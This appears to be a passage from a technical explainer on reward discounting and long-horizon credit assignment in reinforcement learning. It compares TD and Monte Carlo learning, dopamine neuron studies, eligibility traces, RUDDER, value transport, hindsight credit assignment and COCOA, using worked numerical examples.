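White demonstrates the same danger with a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger. Each step gives a reward of −1, except for a successful pick-up or drop-off, and each turn adds a small penalty, which doubles when the passenger is on board. A discount of 0.1 on the pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere produced the best route, with a total reward of −7.7. When White lowered the pick-up discount to 0, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the fewest turns, regardless of the turns it would need afterwards, and its total reward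 fell to −8.

In another version, White applied the discount of 0 to the state of being at the pick-up point with the passenger on board. The taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly drove one square away and came back. Because the discount excluded all negative rewards after each return, going back was worth −2.6 and completing the delivery looked worse. When most rewards are negative, a state after which rewards no longer count is attractive for that reason alone.

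A constant discount should also have led to the best route, but in practice it didn't, because the rounding errors in a long sum hid small differences in the penalties for turning. White takes this as a reason to divide long tasks into parts. Fedus and colleagues mention later work from 2019 in which Silviu Pitis derives variable discounts like this from axioms of rational choice.

### Learning over several horizons at once

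If the designer doesn't know where a long horizon is needed, the learner might be able to find out. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* begins with two choices between left and right. In the first, mentioned earlier, left gives an immediate reward of 10, while right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Right is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. In the second, left again gives 10, but right leads to a reward of 200 with a discounted value of $200\gamma^4$, so right is better once γ exceeds about 0.47.

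The forks show how much depends on γ, but they don't yet show a need for several horizons. Any single γ from 0.73 upwards chooses the path with the higher undiscounted return in both forks, which is left in the first and right in the second. The reason to use shorter horizons is that long ones are hard to learn. Researchers compared ten discount factors by the return an agent achieved in a grid where it had to collect 40 rewards. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 when they were spread out. With fewer rewards, larger discount factors did better.

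The method keeps a separate table of action values for each γ. A small network weights each table based on the current state and adds the weighted values. It learns these weights from the TD error of the combined value with γ = 1. The objective therefore stays undiscounted, and the shorter horizons only help the learner estimate it.

They trained the agent on three grid tasks in turn, with 4,000 episodes on each. The first was the collecting task. The second had a goal worth 40 and a penalty of 0.1 for each lava square, and the third had a jackpot of 36 that disappeared after a time limit, plus eight small rewards worth 4 in total. The best single horizons ranged from 16 steps in the first task to 128 in the third. Across ten runs, the combined agent scored between 36 and 40 out of 40, comparable to the best single discount for each task. In the third task it always reached the jackpot but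 was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards, and in five runs the network gave more weight to horizons that were poor choices on their own.

This is encouraging but still far from a general solution. The agent used tables rather than neural networks, and the researchers reset its exploration rate and chose its learning rate by hand at every change of task. Nobody had to pick γ, but the method still depended on knowing when the task had changed. The researchers also didn't compare it with other methods that adapt the discount.

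Using several horizons also lets a learner work out when a reward will come. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 30 in 20 steps is worth 3.65, the same as a reward of 3.65 now. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 24.5. The ratio of the two values, $(0.99/0.9)^{20} \approx 6.7$, depends only on the delay, so a learner with both estimates can recover the 20 steps and then the 30. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested this in simulation on a track of 15 states. Agents with three discount factors could report a reward's timing separately from its size, which agents with one discount factor couldn't do reliably.

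### Do dopamine neurons use different discounts?

Neuroscientists have long compared the activity of dopamine neurons to the TD error, the gap between a value estimate and the updated estimate that follows it. In the simplest version of this theory, all the neurons use the same discount. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed a model in which many small learners each discount exponentially at their own rate and together discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues later looked for this range of rates in the brains of mice.

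In their main experiment, eight mice learned that four odours each predicted a drop of water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The researchers recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, such as a strong enough response to the odours. On average, the neurons responded less to odours that predicted a longer wait, as the theory requires. But individual neurons differed widely. Some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others showed a gradual decline in response across all four.

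An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbola. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 9.4 seconds away keeps about 0.4% of its value at the mean discount factor and about 9% at one standard deviation above it. The researchers could also use the pattern of responses across the group to work out which delay an odour predicted, much as the 20 steps can be worked out from the two estimates above.

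In another experiment, Masset and colleagues recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice as a virtual corridor moved past the animals, bringing them closer to a reward. As the reward approached, activity rose significantly in 53 neurons and fell in 32. The researchers could explain both patterns with one shared value function and a different discount for each neuron. For the 43 neurons recorded in both experiments, the two estimates of each neuron's discount had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount is partly a fixed property of the cell, although the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

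Other recordings support the general picture. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region that receives many dopamine fibres, work over different time horizons. However, *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that dopamine ramped up towards a reward in a similar virtual corridor only when the gaps between trials were short. A neuron's ramp therefore depends on the timing of the task as well as on any discount the cell may have.

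In their two experiments, Masset and colleagues never gave the mice a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They used each animal's licking before the water arrived to measure how it discounted delay, but this measure didn't correlate with the neurons' discount rates. Researchers don't yet know how the brain might combine these different rates into a single decision.

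## Why is a late reward slow to learn from?

Without a discount, the objective ranks the investment project correctly. Suppose also that the learner must make all 20 payments every time, so it always reaches the reward of 30 and only has to estimate the project's value, which is +10. An ordinary TD learner still gets the sign of that value wrong for more than 200 runs.

### TD learning on the investment project

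Every estimate starts at zero, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Each update keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the sum of the reward just received and the next state's estimate. In the first run, the estimate for the state just before the payoff rises to 3 and the other 20 estimates fall to −0.1. In the second run, the estimate one step earlier rises to 0.11, because the next state's estimate is now 3, while the estimate at the start falls to −0.2. The payoff's effect moves back one state per run and first reaches the start in run 21, when it adds $30 \times 0.1^{21}$, or $3 \times 10^{-20}$, to the estimate there.

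To find the estimate after $n$ runs, picture a counter at the start of the project. In each run it moves one step forward with probability 0.1 and collects that step's reward, and otherwise it stays where it is. The TD estimate at the start equals the total that the counter collects on average. If $X$ is its number of moves, which follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and probability 0.1, then

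$$V_n(\text{start}) = 30\,P(X \ge 21) - \mathbb{E}[\min(X, 20)]$$

| Runs | Share of the payoff that has reached the start | Estimate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | −2.0 |
| 100 | 0.1% | −10.0 |
| 143 | 5% | −12.8 |
| 200 | 44% | −5.1 |
| 300 | 97% | +9.2 |

The learner finds out about the penalties long before the reward. After 100 runs, the counter has moved about 10 steps on average, so the estimate includes about 10 penalties and almost none of the late reward of 30. The estimate keeps falling until run 143 and turns positive only after about 220 runs. A learner that could quit would have reason to do so well before then.

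A higher learning rate helps here because nothing in the project is random. At α = 0.5 the payoff takes about 42 runs to reach the start, and at α = 1 every estimate is exact after 21. But if the rewards are noisy, a high α makes the estimate follow the noise. If the targets have variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate's variance settles at $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 5% of $\sigma^2$ at α = 0.1 and 33% at α = 0.5.

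The error that TD learning reduces at each step is also a poor guide to how wrong the first estimate is. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, work this out for a chain of states under a fixed policy. Let $e_t$ be the mismatch at step $t$, meaning the estimate there minus the next reward and the next estimate. If the value at the end of the chain is known, the error in the estimate at step $t$ is the sum of all the later mismatches:

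$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \cdots + e_{H-1}$$

Suppose a task has 400 steps and a typical mismatch of 0.1 at each step. If the mismatches are independent noise, they partly cancel and the first estimate is off by about 2, since the error grows with the square root of the number of steps. If they all have the same sign, the first estimate is off by 40, even though the training loss is the same.

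### Monte Carlo estimates and unrelated rewards

A Monte Carlo learner records the whole return, so its estimate at the start of the investment project is exactly +10 after one run. That estimate doesn't depend on any other estimate or on the length of the delay. But long returns are noisy.

Suppose that on each of the 21 steps the learner also wins or loses 3 on a coin toss that has nothing to do with the project. The average return is still +10, but each toss adds 9 to the variance of the return, for a total of 189 and a standard deviation of 13.7. About one finished run in five has a negative total. The learner needs 189 runs to estimate the average return with a standard error of 1. If another 1,000 such tosses follow the payoff in the same episode, it needs about 9,200 runs for the same precision.

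One-step TD avoids most of this noise. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, which introduces a learning method for delayed rewards, divide the variance of a return into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s,a) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl[q_\pi(s',a')\bigr] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G' \mid s',a')\bigr]$$

These are the noise in the next reward, the noise in the next state and action, and all the randomness after that. A single TD update leaves out the last part because it uses a stored estimate in place of the later rewards. If we treat the next estimate as fixed, the target for the first state in the coin-toss example has a variance of 9 instead of 189. But over many updates that estimate is noisy too. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) derives an upper bound on TD's variance that builds up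 from one state to the next, much as the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate does.

TD's lower variance doesn't make it better than Monte Carlo on this project. After 189 runs, the Monte Carlo estimate is 10 with a standard error of 1, while the TD estimate is still about −7.6 on average. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) explains why TD has little advantage on a chain like this one. If the learner can reach a state from only one other state, the two always appear in the same runs, so using one estimate to update the other (known as bootstrapping) is unlikely to help.

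TD helps when many paths lead to the same place. Suppose the learner can choose among 50 opening moves that have slightly different negative rewards and all lead to the start of the noisy project, and it has tried each move four times. A Monte Carlo estimate for one move averages only four returns and has a standard error of about 7, so the ranking of the moves is mostly luck. TD can use all 200 runs to estimate the project's value, then add that estimate to each move's immediate reward. Any error in the estimate is the same for all 50 moves, so it doesn't affect their ranking. However, one-step TD is slow to learn the project's value.

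A single task can contain both difficulties. In Chain-and-Split, a test environment that Ramesh and colleagues built, only the first action matters. One choice leads down a long chain to a guaranteed reward of 0.01, and the others have random consequences. Long returns suit the chain and bootstrapping suits the random branches, so no fixed compromise between them suits the whole task.

Monte Carlo estimates are also unbiased only for the policy that produced the data. If the recorded runs come from someone who tossed a coin before each payment, their average return is about −1, which is a poor estimate of the return for a learner that always pays. Xu and colleagues show that when a learner uses long returns from another policy's data, the bias can approach the number of steps times the average amount by which the recorded actions are worse than the learner's own. If they are 0.05 worse on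 average over 400 steps, the estimate is too low by about 20.

### Is TD exponentially slow?

In the investment project, the counter moves 0.1 steps per run, so a project twice as long takes about twice as many runs. This growth is roughly linear, whereas Arjona-Medina and colleagues state that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps between an action and its reward.

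The theorem describes each state's first update, assuming that all estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and α is below 1. The state $i$ steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than run $i$, and that update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, which gives the $3 \times 10^{-20}$ above. The paper also shows that with eligibility traces, a standard extension of TD that passes each error straight back to earlier states, the amount passed back shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where λ is a setting below 1.

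The theorem is correct, but a tiny first update doesn't imply exponentially many updates. Without its payments, the investment project meets all these assumptions, and the estimate at the start is $30\,P(X \ge 21)$. That is 13.2 after 200 runs and 29.1 after 300, because the later updates are far larger than the first. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They cite a 1999 report by Beleznay, Grobler and Szepesvári, according to which TD with a fixed learning rate on one fixed path is "superquadratic", and say that their own claim concerns learners that follow random paths.

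Random paths can indeed make the delay exponentially costly. Return to the lamp whose colour the learner picks at each of the 20 payments, and suppose the state records every colour picked so far. There are now 1,048,576 different states just before the payoff, and a learner that picks at random sees each of them about once in a million runs. The 30 can't move back from any of them until the learner happens to repeat all 20 choices. If the state leaves out the colours, there is only one such state and the project is a simple chain again. So the cost depends on how often the learner returns to the same states, as well as on the delay. (Monte Carlo has no trouble at the start of either version, since every run begins there.)

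A shrinking learning rate has a similar effect even on a fixed path. If the $i$-th update uses a rate of $1/i$, every estimate is a plain average of its past targets, including the early ones that were wrong. The counter then makes only about $\ln n + 0.58$ moves in $n$ runs. The estimate at the start takes roughly half a billion runs to reach half of the payoff, compared with about 200 runs at a fixed rate of 0.1.

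RUDDER's other theorem concerns Monte Carlo. A random reward or transition at one step adds variance to the estimate for every earlier state that can lead there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues count these states by assuming that the links between successive steps are random, that each state belongs to one time step, and that the noise comes from a single state. Suppose the noise affects $m$ states at one step, and each of them has $c$ predecessors among the $N$ states at the step before. Any one of those $N$ states has no link to a particular affected state with probability $q = 1 - c/N$, and no link to any of the $m$ with probability $q^m$. The expected number of affected states at the earlier step is therefore

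$$N\,(1 - q^m)$$

If each step has 1,000 states and each state has two predecessors, the noise affects about 31 states five steps earlier and about 490 ten steps earlier. The number of affected states then levels off just below 800 per step, so the total across all steps grows exponentially at first and linearly after that.

This is a count of estimates, and it doesn't mean that any one of them needs exponentially many runs. The variance of a Monte Carlo average is still inversely proportional to the number of returns in it. In the investment project, where each state has one predecessor, noise in the payoff affects just one estimate per step. The theorem matters most for a learner that must get many estimates right at once. RUDDER addresses both problems with reward redistribution, which moves parts of the late reward to the earlier steps that helped produce it.

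Theorists still can't say in general how much bootstrapping helps. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) bounds the error after a finite number of updates for TD methods that add up $n$ rewards before using an estimate, but it describes the effect of bootstrapping as hard to analyse.

### What happened when researchers delayed the rewards

*TD or Not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled comparison of TD and Monte Carlo methods using neural networks. The agent moved through a 3D maze, seen in the first person, and collected health kits while its health kept falling. Each kit gave a reward of +1. In the delayed versions, the reward and the gain in health arrived 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps after the agent picked up the kit. The TD methods added up 5 or 20 rewards before bootstrapping, while the Monte Carlo method added up 32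 rewards and ignored any later ones.

| Delay | Monte Carlo and 20-step TD | 5-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (about 0.2 seconds) | score falls by 8–12% | score falls by 30–40% |
| 8 steps (about 1 second) | score falls by 30–70% | agent can hardly survive an episode |
| 32 steps | trivial score | trivial score |

The Monte Carlo method beat the others throughout the delayed tasks, and its score fell most slowly. However, part of the gap between the methods could come from missing information as well as from slower learning. The network received only the current image, the agent's health and the time, none of which showed that the agent had picked up a kit and was waiting for the reward. A 5-step method with an 8-step delay therefore has to bootstrap from a state that looks as if nothing has happened. In the investment project, this would be like hiding how many payments the learner has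 made.

Cutting off the returns at 32 steps limited their noise, and the Monte Carlo method did worse with a longer horizon. But it scored only 43.3, against 75.9 for 20-step TD, when the episode ended at the first kit, so that the only reward came on the last step. TD was also better in simple grid worlds. Amiranashvili and colleagues think Monte Carlo did better in the maze because it trained the visual part of the network better, since its targets are real outcomes and not the network's own estimates. In a related shooting game, they trained the visual part with each method, froze it, and then trained the rest with 20-step TD. The score was 31.8 when the visual part was trained with Monte Carlo and 18.0 when it was trained with TD. All their scores average the best snapshots from three training runs, so small differences are hard to trust.

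*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test that doesn't involve vision. The learner faces a combination lock, a line of states in which one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted. The researchers trained two versions of DQN, a neural-network form of TD learning, on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states, using recorded data that covered every state. One version bootstrapped after every step and the other after 64 steps. The correct values were the same for both, but the one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer, and its value estimates had large errors.

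This is good evidence that the number of bootstrapping steps matters in itself, because the data covered everything the learner needed to know. The experiment doesn't test pure Monte Carlo, since even the 64-step version bootstraps many times on a long lock. Park and colleagues also trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. None solved all four tasks, and a much larger network didn't fix this. They favour the explanation that errors accumulate over the long horizon.

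Two later studies used similar locks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) found that the order of updates mattered more on longer locks, where a learner that updated its estimates in no particular order increasingly relied on later estimates that weren't accurate yet. Xu and colleagues found that one-step errors accumulated with the horizon, but that a fixed multi-step method failed when the recorded data contained bad actions.

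Bootstrapping still works better than Monte Carlo in some recent work with long tasks. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained a model to predict, at each moment, how likely a robot was to complete its task. The Monte Carlo version labelled every moment of a run with the final result, so a run that went well until the robot dropped the object at the end counted as a failure throughout. The TD version trained each prediction to match the one at the next moment, and its predictions followed the robot's progress much more consistently.

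## Which methods carry credit across a long delay?

One-step TD is slow to propagate a late reward back to the actions that led to it, while Monte Carlo estimates include all the unrelated noise between those actions and the reward. The methods in this section are designed to avoid both problems.

### Eligibility traces

The oldest of these methods is TD(λ). Its target, the λ-return, uses a setting λ between 0 and 1 to mix the two kinds of estimate at every step:

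$$G_t^\lambda = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}^\lambda\bigr]$$

With λ = 0 this is the one-step TD target, and with λ = 1 it is the full Monte Carlo return. A learner can make almost the same updates during the episode by keeping an eligibility trace $e(s)$ for each state, a number that is high if the learner visited the state recently. On every step the learner multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, computes the TD error $\delta_t$, and updates every state in proportion to its trace:

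$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s)$$

In the investment project with γ = 1, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the payoff affects the starting state's estimate in the first run, with a weight of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. That estimate falls to about −2.4 after 10 runs and turns positive after 24. With one-step TD, it takes about nine times as many runs to turn positive.

The first update is still negative, because the 20 payments count as 8.8 and the reward of 30 as only 3.6. A discount of 0.9 would give the same weights, so the first update is positive only if λ is above 0.964, the break-even point for γ. But a low λ does less damage than a low γ, because it slows learning but the estimate under the always-pay policy still ends up at +10.

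Traces are much less useful over long delays. In a project with 200 payments, a λ of 0.9 reduces the payoff's weight at the start to less than a billionth. A λ of 0.995 keeps 37% of it but also lets most of the noise from those 200 steps into the target. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that TD(λ) measures relevance only by time. In the mirror task with the lamp, the last harmless colour choice receives 90% of the error from the −30, while the acceptance that caused it receives 12%.

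### Skipping the predictable stretches

Ramesh and colleagues proposed Chunked-TD, which changes λ from step to step. The learner trains a model to predict the next state under its current policy, and then sets λ to the probability that the model gave to the transition that actually happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \hat P^\pi(S_{t+2} \mid S_{t+1})$$

The traces do not shrink at a transition the model predicted with certainty, but they shrink sharply at one it gave a low probability, and the learner then relies on its stored estimate instead. The idea comes from data compression, where a predictable stretch of a sequence can be left out without losing information.

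Under the always-pay policy, every transition in the investment project is certain, so Chunked-TD learns as fast as Monte Carlo. Under the coin-tossing policy, each payment has a probability of one half, so the payoff reaches the start with a weight of about two millionths. The method therefore needs a predictable policy as well as a predictable environment. A bad model does limited harm because it affects only where the learner bootstraps, and at worst the method becomes one-step TD.

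Ramesh and colleagues tested Chunked-TD on three small tasks, with a separate estimate for every state and action. On Chain-and-Split, it quickly identified the long chain as the best choice. In the second task, the agent collected random amounts of charge at 10 of 200 steps, and its first action added a small bonus to the final reward. Chunked-TD made the fewest wrong first choices across several learning rates.

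In the third task, the agent had to pick up a key on the first of 100 steps and open a door near the end, while four irrelevant bits in the state changed at random on every step. No model can predict those bits, so the traces vanished. The agent missed the treasure in 2,285 of 5,000 episodes on average, compared with 1,881 for one-step TD, though both figures varied enormously between trials. When the researchers split the reward by its source and gave each part its own λ, the agent missed the treasure in only 669 episodes. They acknowledge that learning such a split is difficult in general.

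### RUDDER

RUDDER changes the rewards themselves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Return-equivalent processes have the same best policies, so a designer can move reward between steps as long as each episode's total stays the same.

Their main theorem identifies the best way to move it. It assumes an undiscounted task that pays the whole return at the end. In the investment project, the learner would receive nothing until the project was over, then +10 for finishing or $-k$ for quitting after $k$ payments. Let $\tilde q_t$ be the value, in this delayed version, of the action that the learner takes at step $t$. On average, the best redistributed reward for that action is

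$$\tilde q_t - \tilde q_{t-1}$$

Each action receives the change in the expected final return since the action before it. After any action, the rewards still to come add up to zero on average, so the learner can compare two actions in the same state just by averaging their immediate rewards. (The reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so this is no longer an ordinary MDP.)

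Under the always-pay policy, the expected return is +10 as soon as the learner makes the first payment, so that payment receives +10, and the other payments and the final step receive 0. Quitting after three payments receives −13, because the expected return drops from +10 to −3. Every finished project still totals +10, but no longer has a net-negative stretch.

Under the coin-tossing policy, the first payment instead receives about −2 and the twentieth +14.5, while quitting at the first step receives 0. Only the last four payments look better than quitting, so the learner has to improve its late choices first and work backwards, and reaching those choices takes 16 heads in a row. Redistribution removes the delay, but the first payment is still a bad choice for a learner that will probably quit later.

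The learner doesn't know these action values, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and can keep information in memory cells. At every step of a completed episode, the LSTM predicts the total return, and the change in its prediction becomes the redistributed reward. At the end, RUDDER adds any remaining gap between the predicted and real return, so the rewards still sum to the real return. Successive predictions usually share most of their error, so subtracting one from the next cancels much of it. A network without memory has to predict the return afresh from each state, and small changes in its error can create rewards for actions that had no effect.

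Another problem is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away". In the investment project, the last state shows how many payments the learner made, so an LSTM could predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the payments. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the LSTM the differences between successive states and actions as input. It also keeps a buffer of episodes with surprising returns and trains the LSTM on those more often.

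Even poor predictions leave the best policy unchanged, because the total reward stays the same. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that the learner will converge to an optimal policy, since it may settle on a suboptimal one.

### RUDDER's experiments

Rewards in the Trace-Back task follow the same pattern as in the investment project. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid. If it moves up and then right, it receives −50 at step 2 and +150 at step 20, for a total of 100. Any other first two moves give +50 at step 2 and nothing more. Moves after step 2 don't affect the reward. RUDDER learned the task much faster than the eligibility-trace methods and several kinds of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the learner.

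The comparison put eligibility traces at a disadvantage by fixing λ at 0.9. Only 15% of the +150 reaches the second move in the first update, so the best opening appears to be worth about −27, compared with +50 for the others. The researchers left out Monte Carlo, which should do well here because every episode returns exactly 100 or 50, with no noise from the 18 random moves.

In the bomb task, an agent can defuse a time bomb or run away. Each step towards the bomb has a negative reward and each step away a positive one. If the agent reaches the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, so approaching is better on average. RUDDER was faster than traces, Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures. Its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. It also did best on a third task, in which only the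 first action mattered and large random rewards followed.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. If the two were equally likely to win each game, RUDDER would still win at least 29 about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general advantage. RUDDER also learned faster in 32 games and slower in 20. The improvement was clearest in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. All scores are averages over three training runs.

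The researchers had tuned the shared settings for PPO alone, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. They note that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time. They also note that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari tests they trained it on pieces of only 500 frames. Another limit they list is that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

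### Moving value through memory

An agent can assign credit for a late event directly to the earlier moment it depends on, instead of spreading one return over the whole episode. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that stores a compressed description of every step in an external memory. When the agent later predicts its future reward, it searches this memory for relevant descriptions. For example, an agent in front of a locked door can predict its reward better if it retrieves the moment when it did or didn't pick up the key.

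Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong retrieval as a sign that the two moments are connected. Suppose the agent retrieves memories at step $t'$ and gives the memory of step $t$ an attention weight $w_{t'}[t]$. The algorithm then changes the reward at step $t$:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here α is a discount for each jump, not the learning rate, and $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the value estimate just after the retrieval. The action at step $t$ gets credit for the later value at once, however many steps lie between them. The algorithm transports value only to steps at least one effective horizon earlier, because the ordinary discounted return already carries credit to more recent steps.

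In the Key-to-Door task, the agent can pick up a key in one room, then spends a long period collecting apples before reaching a door that only the key opens. At 15 steps per second, a 30-second interval contains 450 steps, and a discount factor of 0.96 per step reduces a reward at the end of it to about a hundred-millionth of its value. The agent with value transport learned to fetch the key, while the comparison agents did not do so reliably.

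The apples hindered learning more than the delay did. When the reward from apples varied little, even a simpler agent with γ = 1 and no external memory learned to take the key, but its performance fell as the variation grew. In a related task, the agent had to find a coloured square to be able to recognise its colour later. Agents without value transport could learn this when the apples were worth nothing, but failed when each apple was worth 5 points.

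Value transport also works when every outcome is negative. In the Two Negative Keys task, taking the red key leads to a reward of −1, taking the blue key to −10, and taking neither to −20. The agent learned to take the red key. This is a useful test because a method that links actions only to success would have nothing to link. If a missed retrieval kept the agent from connecting a key with its later penalty, taking that key could seem to carry no penalty.

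Hung and colleagues describe value transport as a heuristic. The agent may retrieve a memory for a reason unrelated to what it did at the time, and the extra reward then pushes its behaviour in the wrong direction. On a set of standard tasks without long delays, the agent generally did as well with value transport as without it, but did slightly worse on one task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that value transport, unlike RUDDER's redistribution, does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

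### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment replaces elapsed time with a probability. Once the learner has reached a later state $y$, it considers how likely it is to have taken action $a$ earlier, in state $x$. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare that probability, $h_k(a \mid x, y)$, with the policy's ordinary probability of choosing $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h_k(a \mid x,y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{reach } y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{reach } y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x)}$$

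A ratio above 1 means that the action made the later state more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that weighting each later reward by this ratio gives the correct action value:

$$q_\pi(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, R_k\Bigr]$$

Suppose a learner chooses between two doors with equal probability. The left door leads to a treasure room 90% of the time, the right door 30% of the time, and the treasure is worth 10. The learner reaches the room in 60% of its runs, and in three quarters of those it went left. The ratio of that share to the original probability of going left is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. For the right door, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This gives the correct action values, 0.6 × 1.5 × 10 = 9 for left and 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 for right. If the room contained a penalty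 of −10 instead, the same ratios would give −9 and −3.

Every run updates the values of both doors, including the one the learner didn't open. If the learner also finds coins in a corridor that both doors lead to, the ratio there is 1, so those coins don't affect the comparison between the doors. A longer delay doesn't reduce any of these ratios.

The researchers tested hindsight credit assignment on three small tasks of their own, averaging 100 runs of each. In one, the agent's first choice led to a reward or a penalty at the end. The states in between looked the same whichever choice it had made, and random rewards arrived along the way. Bootstrapping after three steps failed because the choice could not be inferred from those states, and the noise hurt Monte Carlo's performance. Hindsight credit assignment held up best as the noise increased.

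A second version conditions on the total return instead of a later state. It did no better than the standard method on that task, because it first had to learn the distribution of the noise. It also requires that every action could lead to every return the policy might produce. The investment project breaks this condition, since a learner that quits immediately can't receive +10. Under the coin-tossing policy, the formula gives quitting at the start an advantage of 0, but the true advantage is about +1.

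The probabilities are also hard to learn. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) examines how to estimate them efficiently from limited data, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the practical difficulties of estimating the ratio. The correct probabilities change whenever the policy changes, so old experience quickly becomes misleading.

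### Would the reward have come anyway?

A less obvious flaw of using later states is that irrelevant actions can receive credit. In the investment project, the lamp's colour has no effect on the payoff of 30. Suppose the learner chooses red or blue at random, and the state records the colour. If it chose red, the probability of red given the state at the payoff is 1. The hindsight ratio is then 1/0.5 = 2 for red and 0 for blue, so red receives credit for the payoff.

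Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit assignment is the same as REINFORCE. REINFORCE is the basic method that makes each action in an episode more or less likely according to all the rewards that followed it, so the noise from unrelated rewards returns. Camera images and other detailed observations come close to meeting this condition, because almost any action changes some detail.

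Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), measures what an action contributes to a rewarding outcome $u$. In the simplest version, $u$ is just the size of the reward. The contribution coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1} p^\pi(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1} p^\pi(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1$$

The coefficient compares how often the outcome is expected after action $a$ with how often it is expected under the policy as a whole. The lamp is no more likely to be red in runs that end with 30 than in other runs, so its coefficient is 0. Under the coin-tossing policy, paying doubles the chance of the 30, so its coefficient is +1, and the coefficient for quitting is −1.

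The resulting updates are correct on average as long as $u$ contains enough information to predict the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also proved, for a simplified task with one decision and one rewarding step, that the variance is lowest when $u$ contains nothing beyond the reward. But if an unrelated prize in the same episode also gave a reward of 30, the learner would mix up what caused each. When different objects may give the same reward, Meulemans and colleagues instead use a learned description of the rewarding object.

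In the COCOA paper's version of Key-to-Door, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while hindsight credit assignment and the standard methods got worse. A comparison with the exact policy updates also showed that COCOA's estimates had lower bias and variance. This supports the paper's explanation of why COCOA learned faster, though the researchers designed the tasks specifically to test long-term credit assignment.

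### What later tests found

The inventors of these methods reported most of the large gains. Other groups have reused some of the tasks, but reusing a task does not necessarily reproduce the original result. Key-to-Door has become a common test, and the second Chunked-TD task was a variant of one from the RUDDER paper. Ramesh and colleagues compared Chunked-TD with ordinary traces on that variant, so they did not test RUDDER's advantage.

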